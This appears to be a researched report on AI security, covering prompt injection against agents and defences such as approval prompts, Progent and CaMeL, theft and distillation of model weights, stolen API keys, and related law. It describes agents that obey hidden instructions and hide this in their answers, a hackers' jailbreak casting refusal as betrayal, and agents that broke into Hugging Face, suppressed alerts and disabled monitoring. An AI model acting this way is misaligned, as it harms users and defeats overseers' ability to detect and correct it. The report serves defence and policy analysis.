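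Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* reports a much milder result from a simpler test. The testers hid an instruction in a web page and gave the link to twelve consumer assistants. One obeyed and three warned the user. The testers relied on their server's logs because assistants had misreported their own behaviour in earlier tests. Both results could be right, because a crude trick on an assistant that only summarises a page is much easier to resist than a tailored document given to an agent with many powers.

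Criminals have begun trying to attack agents with hidden instructions. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found live websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. The websites show that criminals are targeting real users, but not that any agent has paid them.

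The danger to ordinary users is well demonstrated, but the damage so far is largely unknown. Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. That average doesn't show how many breaches there were, and the cost of a company's breach can include legal fees and repairs as well as anything stolen.

Some of that damage may go unnoticed. In most of the contest's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer hid what had happened, and thousands of attacks met that condition. A user whose agent paid a false invoice and then reported nothing unusual would probably blame an employee or the bank first. Low numbers of reported victims are some evidence that the damage is limited, but weaker evidence than they would be for a crime that victims always notice.

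### Asking the user

An agent can ask its user to approve risky actions, such as sending a file or paying a bill, before it takes them. The user can then block a harmful action even when a hostile email has completely fooled the model. But approving actions takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

People also stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless. If Calder's agent asks an employee for approval 100 times a day and one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, the first bad request will appear after about 100 working days, on average. By then the employee is very likely approving requests without reading them.

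An agent's request for approval may mislead the user. Dziemian and colleagues note that a hijacked model can invent a plausible reason for its actions, and that the full log of those actions is usually too long and complicated for a user to check. Approval should work better if the agent asks rarely and if the real recipient and attachment are displayed by the ordinary program around the model, which text in an email cannot manipulate. An employee who sees "bank statements, to an address you have never used" has a fair chance of stopping the theft.

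### Narrower permissions

Calder can also give its agent fewer powers. An agent that cannot open the bank statements cannot send them to anyone, even if an email contains instructions to do so. But a useful agent needs some powers, and an attacker can misuse those. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a planted instruction that can make an agent with permission to send email leak sensitive data in a plausible-looking message.

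More detailed rules help with this. A system called Progent checks every action an agent attempts against a list of rules, such as one that lets it email only existing customers. Its developers reported that it cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a small open-weight model and found a drop from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then designed an attack specifically against Progent, which succeeded 2.6% of the time.

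This is encouraging, because most of the filters and training methods had failed at this point. But the researchers tried only one hand-written attack on one weak model, and they say a stronger attack might succeed. They also criticise developers for testing most defences of this type only against fixed attacks, which is how developers tested the defences that later failed. Still, a fixed rule is harder to get around than a filter, because the attacker has to persuade the model and also find a harmful action that the rules allow.

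### Keeping strangers' text away from decisions

The most ambitious designs prevent outsiders' text from determining any of the agent's actions. AI News describes a simple version, in which a small "sanitiser" model reads a web page and passes a plain summary to the main agent. An attacker who hijacks the small model through the page gains no powers to misuse, but might still influence the summary that the main agent reads.

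CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, addresses that weakness. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. One model sees the user's request but no outside text, and writes a plan as a short computer program. A second model reads the outside text but has no tools and cannot change the plan. An ordinary program carries out the plan, records where each piece of information came from and who may see it, and checks each action against rules before performing it.

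Suppose a Calder employee says, "Find the contact address in Marlow Foods' email and send them our rates." The planning model writes three steps: fetch the email, have the second model extract the address, and send the rates to that address. A hidden instruction to fetch the bank statements has no effect, because the plan has no such step. The hidden text could still make the second model return the thief's address instead of Marlow's. But the program records that the address came from an outsider's email, so a rule can stop it from sending anything confidential there.

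Calder would have to write that rule carefully, because a ban on sending anything to an address found in an email would block replies to most new customers. A better rule would let the agent send the standard rates to anyone, but bank statements only to addresses Calder has entered itself. Someone has to make such decisions for every kind of document and action, and a small company may not have anyone with the time or knowledge to do it.

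In tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL blocked every injection of the kind it is designed to stop. It completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an agent without it. It also used about 2.8 times as many tokens, so the agent cost nearly three times as much to run. The added security may be worth this to a bank, but probably not to a company that mainly wants help with its newsletter.

CaMeL also has gaps. Its developers showed that information can leak indirectly, through what the agent does rather than what it sends. The design treats everything the user types as trusted, so an employee who pastes a stranger's text into a request gives that text the user's authority. Vague requests such as "deal with the overnight email" are a large part of the appeal of agents, but CaMeL is poorly suited to them because the planning model has to choose the steps without seeing what is in the emails.

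CaMeL checks each action only when the agent is about to perform it, so a long job may fail at the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to check the whole plan before the agent starts. If Calder required an employee's approval before any payment, CaMeLoT could reject a plan with no approval step and send it back to the planning model for repair. The check is cautious and blocks some safe plans.

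OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and Kurakin and colleagues also conclude that developers should not rely on hardening the model alone. Calder could follow that advice without adopting CaMeL by splitting its agent in two. One agent would read strangers' mail and draft replies but have no access to financial records, while the other would prepare payments from the booking system and never see an email. Employees would have to transfer some information between the two by hand. A hostile email that fooled the first agent would not reach the bank statements, though it might cause that agent to leave a real customer out of the morning's summary.

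## Whether developers can keep models and accounts from thieves

Calder Freight can limit what its agent reads and does, but only the developer can protect the model's weights. Leading developers can probably keep the weights from ordinary criminals, but probably not from a determined effort by one of the most capable states. Most thieves would find it easier to run the model on someone else's account or train their own model on its answers.

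### What a thief gains

A thief who runs a stolen copy of a model escapes the developer's monitoring and can also stop the model from refusing requests. Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that a thief can remove the safety training the developer added before release.

The thief also avoids the cost of training. RAND (2024) cited reports that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, so a thief could produce a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, for $5 or less. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but might be able to work it out from the weights themselves.

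RAND counted at least one known leak, and arguably two, of the weights of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Developers can't reverse such a leak because they have no way to find and delete every copy.

The large size of a model's weights helps developers protect them. The weights of the best models already took up terabytes in 2024. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy one terabyte in less than three hours. If the hardware limited outgoing data to 100 kilobytes a second, the same theft would take nearly four months, and someone would have a good chance of noticing. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and badly hamper legitimate work.

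### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed about thirty experts, including government security specialists and senior staff of AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine categories. Many are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting an unpatched flaw. Others involve bribery, extortion, armed break-ins or getting an accomplice hired. One of the cheaper tools is a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

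RAND also divided attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states. The experts estimated how likely each class was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. Eight of the methods were probably beyond the three weakest classes but feasible for the strongest states. RAND also described the security needed to stop each class.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what RAND expects |
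|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | A login check besides the password; basic security training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, not on staff computers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees | Access to the weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
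| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except those in use for customers; eight independent layers |

If an attacker has an even chance of defeating any one layer, the chance of defeating two is 25%, falling to about 6% for four and 0.4% for eight. These figures assume that the layers are independent. They aren't if one administrator can switch off several at once, which is one reason some of RAND's experts wanted at most a few dozen people to have access to the weights. Others thought such a drastic cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

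A developer also has to defend against many methods at once. If a thief has ten independent routes to the weights, each with a 5% chance of success, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will work. Closing one route only lowers that to 37%. RAND therefore warned that heavy spending on software security would not make up for a badly guarded building or a forgotten second copy of the weights.

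The scale is based on expert judgement, and the experts agreed much more about the lower levels than the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. SL1 to SL3 are therefore useful as a checklist, but SL4 and SL5 are closer to informed guesses. Evidence to settle the matter is scarce, because most of the major state operations that RAND's national security experts knew of never became public.

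### Why SL5 takes years

RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. It published a first draft of its requirements in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into ten families taken from an American government catalogue of security controls, and assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

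In their design, the weights stay in a "Weight Enclave", a group of computers in a single building that run only approved software. Hardware limits how much data can leave, so a thief who defeated every other defence would still struggle to copy the weights. Researchers work on a larger network around the enclave, which has no connection to the internet. The rooms have no windows except where safety rules require them, and shielding keeps radio signals from escaping. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people must always be present.

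A company can change its password rules in a week, but it would find it very hard to add this shielding and soundproofing to a finished data centre. If construction took two years, a data centre started in January 2028 would not be ready until 2030. The Task Force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of choosing to, so they would have to build the slow parts before they knew whether they needed them.

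Chips also take years to develop. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that keep the weights secret even after an intruder has taken over the computer around them. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, part of this protection depends on the computer's ordinary processor, and makers of commercial chips don't promise that their chips will resist physical tampering. Designers settle such features early, so an AI company that waits for the finished chip is too late to ask for them.

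The plan suits a model that a company uses internally better than one it sells. Customers need to reach a model over the internet, but the Task Force's isolated network is for development, training and internal use. In 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads the Task Force, left open whether a company at SL5 could answer customers' requests at all. The Task Force is mainly concerned with companies close to automating their own AI research, and such a company's most valuable model might well be unreleased.

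Vetting staff is another unsolved problem. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of vetting, but they are unsure whether a private company can do this well enough without the government's help. Thiergart said in 2025 that American security clearances took too long for the industry, which also relies heavily on foreign engineers.

### Protecting research methods

A rival could also steal the methods that make a model good. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls these methods "algorithmic insights". An insight may fit in a few lines of code, and a researcher can memorize it. The limit on outgoing data that would delay a thief with a terabyte of weights therefore does not protect these insights.

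Between 2012 and 2023, improvements in these methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that was two years behind and stole the latest methods would need only an eighth as much computing power as before to reach the same performance.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain such methods and define five more security levels for protecting them. Their main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people know all of it. But researchers make progress partly by discussing each other's work, and the higher levels might also restrict their travel and contact with outsiders. A company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its methods.

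The people RAND consulted thought that even the weakest class of attacker could exploit staff and sloppy procedures. An employee may also give away a method by accident at a conference or a party.

### How secure the leading developers are

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few may have begun on SL4, while some were at "a much lower security point". She said no developer had published its level, so her estimate was an impression from working with the companies. She also had a reason to stress the shortcomings, since she was trying to persuade policymakers to fund improvements.

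Her estimate is now eighteen months old, and the companies may have improved since. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, which suggests that the companies take the problem seriously but doesn't show how well they protect their own weights. The Task Force still described SL5 as a goal for 2028 or 2029, so it evidently did not think anyone had reached it by March 2026. On research methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggested only tentatively that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures for the lower levels.

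The companies' statements about their security mostly concern particular incidents. After each of the two October incidents below, the company said it had found no sign that anyone had taken its weights. A company is well placed to check this, but outsiders have to take its word. Even if nothing was stolen, that does not show which attackers the company could have stopped.

The gap between SL2 and SL3 matters most for stopping insiders. RAND did not include dishonest employees among the attackers that SL2 should stop, and called them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. The Office of Technology Assessment gave Congress much the same warning in 1986.

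### Cathedral and Anthropic's business systems

In late October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral said its AI agents had got into Anthropic's systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they reached systems for sales, human resources and IT. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) traces the entry to flaws in business software that Anthropic used. RAND's list of 38 methods includes attacks through suppliers, so this route was already known.

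The agents found salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and messages on Slack, the company's internal chat service, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) adds that the intrusion exposed some customers' contact and account details. Anthropic said the agents did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

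Anthropic also said it had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, had blocked the access the same day and had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk to national security and of breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed the standards of security research. Both had reputations to protect, but they broadly agree about what the agents reached.

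The case is mildly reassuring about the security of model weights. A company should keep its sales records and its models on separate systems, and Anthropic apparently did. But the agents may not have tried to reach the weights, so their failure to get them is weak evidence of how well Anthropic guards them.

The case is more worrying for research methods, because people discuss them in meetings and chat messages. Nobody has reported that the agents found any. A list of salaries could also help a spy decide whom to bribe or recruit. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, told The Washington Post that connecting outside applications to company systems was already an enormous problem for everyone. Calder, which uses outside software for nearly everything, would find it even harder to check each supplier.

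### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a recording device in a conference room used by executives. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of the television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that OpenAI used its own models to help trace the device. The company called in the FBI, and on 9 October agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, whom the company has dismissed.

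Prosecutors say cameras recorded the employee several times near the room, which he had no authority to use. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and prosecutors say it filmed him looking behind the television on 5 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) adds that security staff found a similar recorder the same day in an unattended bag, along with his wallet and identification. The contents of the device behind the television were encrypted.

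The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announces a single charge against the man, of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that prosecutors have since alleged that he was in contact with the Saudi royal family. They also say that the Saudi government paid for one-way tickets home for his wife and son, and that a Saudi military official later booked them on another flight.

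The engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November. His lawyers say that the military official is his wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on one by The Wall Street Journal. One of them called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). No court has decided whether he planted the device, and the complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with any recordings.

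OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. A small recorder could not have copied the weights, but it could have picked up executives discussing research or business plans, the kind of leak that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider so hard to prevent. Whoever planted it, the device apparently went unnoticed for only about two days, so OpenAI's security worked fairly well after failing to keep it out.

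The accusation has a precedent. In 2024 the Department of Justice charged a Google engineer with copying AI trade secrets to his personal account while secretly working with Chinese AI companies. Thiergart said he had taken more than 500 documents about chip design. Neither engineer was charged with stealing weights.

### Running a model at someone else's expense

A hacker who wants to use a good model for a week has little reason to attempt any of this. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a thriving black market in the keys that companies use to reach AI models. Thieves collect many of these keys from badly secured programs that route requests to several AI services. Some owners have never changed the default password on these programs, a mistake that also helped the 414s break into computers in 1983.

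Google's analysts also found that Xanthorox, a hacking service, ran on several commercial AI products, including Google's Gemini, although its sellers advertised it as their own private AI. The analysts concluded that criminals struggle to build their own models and depend on established ones, so they need a steady supply of other people's keys.

Some thieves don't need a key, because they can use models on servers that are exposed to the internet. Researchers have found about 175,000 exposed servers in more than 130 countries running Ollama, a program many people use to run open-weight models on their own servers, according to the security company Sysdig. In June 2026 Sysdig saw a hacker use exposed models to direct an automated hacking tool.

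The security company Symantec caught a more ambitious example that summer. It had set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and hackers sent it all of their agent's instructions, believing a real model would carry them out. According to *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026), the agent was meant to connect to a stranger's model, then look for new targets, break into them, steal passwords and databases, and install programs that earn cryptocurrency for the hackers. It could take up to 100,000 steps without asking for approval.

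The instructions contained a jailbreak in case the model came from a company that trains its models to refuse. They described reading passwords and keys as ordinary programming work and banned words such as "illegal" and "ethical" from the code the model wrote. They also cast the model as a fictional companion devoted to the hacker and treated any refusal as a betrayal. The hackers named the setting for unsupervised work "Skynet", after the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films.

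The decoy never ran the instructions, so they show only what the hackers wanted to do. It received more than 127,000 requests, but most came from people or programs scanning for AI services, trying out stolen keys or looking for exposed settings. Those figures show strong demand for free access to AI, but not how many victims there were.

If a thief used Calder's key to attack other companies, the developer would see the attacks coming from Calder's account and might close it, while the thief moved on to another account. Stolen access therefore weakens one of the main defences against misuse, because closing an account does little to stop a hacker who doesn't own it. It also makes studies of banned accounts harder to interpret.

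This is still a much smaller loss than a theft of weights. Calder can cancel the key, and a spending limit would cap the bill. The developer can also keep monitoring the model and improving its refusals. No developer monitors an exposed Ollama server, so its owner has to notice the intruder and shut them out.

### Training a model on another model's answers

Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without needing its weights. A developer collects many questions, puts them to a strong model and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, called the student, to give similar answers. The technique is common and often legitimate. Google sells a service for it, but forbids customers to distil its Gemini models without permission.

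Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at extracting Gemini's reasoning. Gemini normally shows users only a summary of the reasoning behind an answer. The senders told it to write out its thinking in the user's language, apparently to train another model to reason in languages other than English. Google says it spotted the campaign as it happened and protected the full reasoning. It can also alter answers to make them less useful for training.

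Answers are cheap compared with training. If each of the 100,000 answers had been 1,000 tokens long, producing them all would have cost about $500 at the rate RAND gave in 2024. A customer would pay more than that, and 100,000 answers are far too few to reproduce everything a large model can do. Even so, a company could buy many times that number for a small fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

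Distillation differs from stealing weights because the student model has its own weights and only imitates the original. Its makers still need a reasonably good model to start from and the computing power to train it, and the student may do badly on questions unlike those they asked the original. A thief with the real weights has the whole model immediately. RAND included distillation among its 38 methods because it was studying the copying and mimicry of models as well as outright theft. A student can have the original's skills without its refusals, so the danger to the public may be similar even if nobody has stolen the weights.

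On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026).

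The Chinese officials were right that distillation is a standard technique, and it is not in itself illegal. But that doesn't answer the complaint that companies broke terms they had accepted. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All three spoke anonymously, and nobody has published a measurement that would settle the question.

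### Whether guarding weights is still worthwhile

Spending heavily to protect the best model's weights may seem pointless if anyone can download a model nearly as good. RAND itself wrote that once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody gains anything by guarding particular copies. Uren similarly argued that open-weight models had made the debate about Mythos moot.

The strongest models stay closed for months before an open-weight model matches them, and defenders can use that time, as Project Glasswing's partners did. A thief who copied Mythos Preview on its first day would have taken away that head start, but one who copied it half a year later would have gained little because a free substitute was nearly ready.

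The delay also suggests that the likeliest thieves of model weights are states and rival companies that want the newest model now, or one that its developer never intends to release. A criminal can wait for the open-weight version. Google's analysts saw no direct attacks on leading models by government-backed groups in 2025, but that finding covers only the groups they track, and they would be least likely to notice the most skilled spies.

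Even if an SL5 facility takes two years to build and each model is worth guarding for only six months, the facility would protect each new model in turn. The case for SL5 is therefore much stronger for a company that keeps producing leading models than for one whose models are no better than the free alternatives.

Thiergart also argues that security would matter even if China caught up, because a rival could sabotage a model instead of copying it. Her argument assumes that AI will soon do much of the research that improves AI, so quickly that a delay of weeks could decide who leads. Sabotage will seem less urgent to someone who doubts this, but a tampered model could still harm a hospital or bank that relied on it.

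Distillation is a better reason for doubt than the open-weight models themselves. Even if a developer guards its weights perfectly, a rival can still buy the model's answers and use them to train its own model. If the American official is right about how much this has helped Chinese companies, then securing weights better would lengthen the lead of the best models only slightly. Developers would also have to check who their customers are and limit how much each can ask, which would inconvenience honest customers too.

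## What laws and official guidance require, and which threat they have in mind

Since August 2025, developers who offer the most capable AI models in the European Union have had a legal duty to protect those models from theft. Few other rules on AI and hacking are as firm. The laws in force mostly cover a few large developers and very serious harm. A company whose AI email agent obeys a stranger's instructions can rely on little except voluntary guidance.

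### Theft from developers

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places special duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". In practice these are the most capable models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. Under Article 55, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the developer must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The developer must also assess and reduce serious risks from the model's use, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*.

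Article 55 does not define "adequate", but a code of practice from July 2025 adds some detail. Signing the code is voluntary, though the European Commission and the member states accept it as a way to show compliance. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the code's safety and security chapter covers theft, unauthorised access and dishonest insiders.

Each company that signs the code has to name the attackers it means to stop. These must include insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state, which is close to RAND's SL3. They must also include any other attackers the company expects. That ought to cover foreign spies, but the code lets the company decide.

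The code also drops these security commitments for a model that is less capable than one anybody can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from it. If open-weight models stay about six months behind the leading models, the code may require developers to protect a leading model for only about six months, though they would still have commercial reasons to guard it after that.

### Hijacked assistants

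*Article 15* of the same Act, published by the European Commission, deals with hijacking. It requires AI systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to change what they are used for, what they produce or how well they work. The article lists poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It does not name prompt injection, but its wording clearly covers a stranger who takes over an agent with a hidden instruction.

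Only makers of "high-risk" systems have this duty, and the category depends mainly on what a system is for. Calder Freight's agent sorts mail and prepares invoices, so it probably isn't high-risk. If Calder used the same agent to rank job applicants in the EU, the agent would be high-risk, and its maker would have to protect it from an applicant who hid an instruction in white type in a CV.

No maker has to comply with these duties yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys and lifts.

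Even then, compliance will be hard to judge. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55. One difficulty is the phrase "appropriate level" of cybersecurity, because a model's results can vary widely between tests. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, did far better in a public hijacking contest than against an automated attacker with many tries. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage common benchmarks, but until regulators agree on some, a maker could report whichever result looks better.

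Britain's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which the government published in January 2025, is closer to Calder's problem. It covers ordinary AI systems as well as high-risk ones, and it lists indirect prompt injection, the kind planted in material an agent reads, among the risks specific to AI. One of its 13 principles is "Enable human responsibility for AI systems". Developers and the organisations that run their systems are supposed to give an AI only the permissions it needs, advice that has also held up best in tests.

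ETSI, a European standards body, has since turned the British code into a European standard, EN 304 223. Both are voluntary. A bank can make the standard binding on a supplier by writing it into their contract, but a firm of forty people usually has to accept the supplier's terms.

NIST, the US federal standards agency, published *Adversarial Machine Learning* in March 2025. It catalogues attacks on AI, including data poisoning, prompt injection and the extraction of private information, along with the known defences and their limits. It gives engineers a shared vocabulary, much as ATT&CK does for ordinary intrusions. NIST cannot require anyone to use the defences.

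### Catastrophes under Californian law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased model weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The state does not set the level of protection, but it can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a company that breaks its own plan.

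A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
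- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The wording on cyberattacks would therefore cover an agent that attacked a hospital unsupervised, but it seems not to cover a criminal who directs an agent through every stage of the same attack, however many patients are harmed. In most of the attacks listed in *AI Hacking Incidents*, AI only assisted a person, so the Californian definition fits the rarer kind.

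Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face unsupervised in 2026, but they injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage. A separate provision covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. It applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in met those conditions.

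### Washington since 2023

President Biden's order of October 2023, which popular accounts credit to a *Mission: Impossible* film, had already required developers to report much of this information. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government their training plans and who held the weights. They also had to describe the "physical and cybersecurity measures taken to protect those model weights" and share the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model misbehave. The order set no minimum level of security and did not stop a company from releasing a model that did badly in those tests.

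Biden's officials were thinking about hacking and loss of control as well as theft. They defined potentially dangerous models to include those capable of "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation against a wide range of potential targets" and those that made possible "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Models could do little of either in 2023. By November 2026, Google had described a criminal system that automatically turns published fixes into exploits. OpenAI had reported that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

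President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finished its proposed rule for regular reporting. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 still took effect a few weeks later.

On 29 September, Trump signed his best-known AI order of 2026, an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, which put the deadline at 28 November. The new name does nothing to protect AI models or email accounts, but the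 definition could matter later because it would determine which systems any new federal rule covered.

Technology executives signed a separate accord the same day, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

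That preference lasted about ten days. In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". After Anthropic disclosed that Claude had misused government websites, the Force announced an industry-wide mandate to report and repair incidents immediately. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) names no law that would let officials punish a company for ignoring the mandate. Biden's order applied to fewer companies and incidents, but it was based on a statute and specified what to report.

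### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. Ordinary hacking laws fit such a case badly because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission, and no person seems to have intended this intrusion. Bonta instead accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers or obstructs the community, such as polluting a river.

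The California Attorney General's Office, in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state's lawyers allege that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. They dismiss talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies" and treat the case as one about a careless company. That is a useful correction because a court can order a company to build a better test environment even if nobody understands why the agents behaved as they did.

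The lawyers also allege that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details. Without those details the number is hard to interpret, because it could include both an agent that read one forbidden file and one that broke into another company.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found. It pointed to the technical report and the independent report it had published (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Other companies' models did get into real systems that summer, so OpenAI's objection has some basis, but it does little to answer the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

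Bonta wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices, make it give up profits from the risky ones, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The deception allegation could cost far more, because California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person misled, and a million misled users would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion. The ordered changes would probably matter most for public safety, since they could apply to tests OpenAI has not yet run.

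The case might tempt other companies to warn the public less, because the state's lawyers cite OpenAI's years of public warnings about AI-powered attacks as evidence that it knew the danger. Laws that require disclosure, as SB 53 does for some risks, reduce that temptation.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is asking similar questions. A spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it began in the summer (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Curi reports that the agency sent the subpoenas on 14 October. Each runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

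On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and it said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi (2026), *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. The FTC uses subpoenas to collect evidence, and it has not accused the companies of breaking the law.

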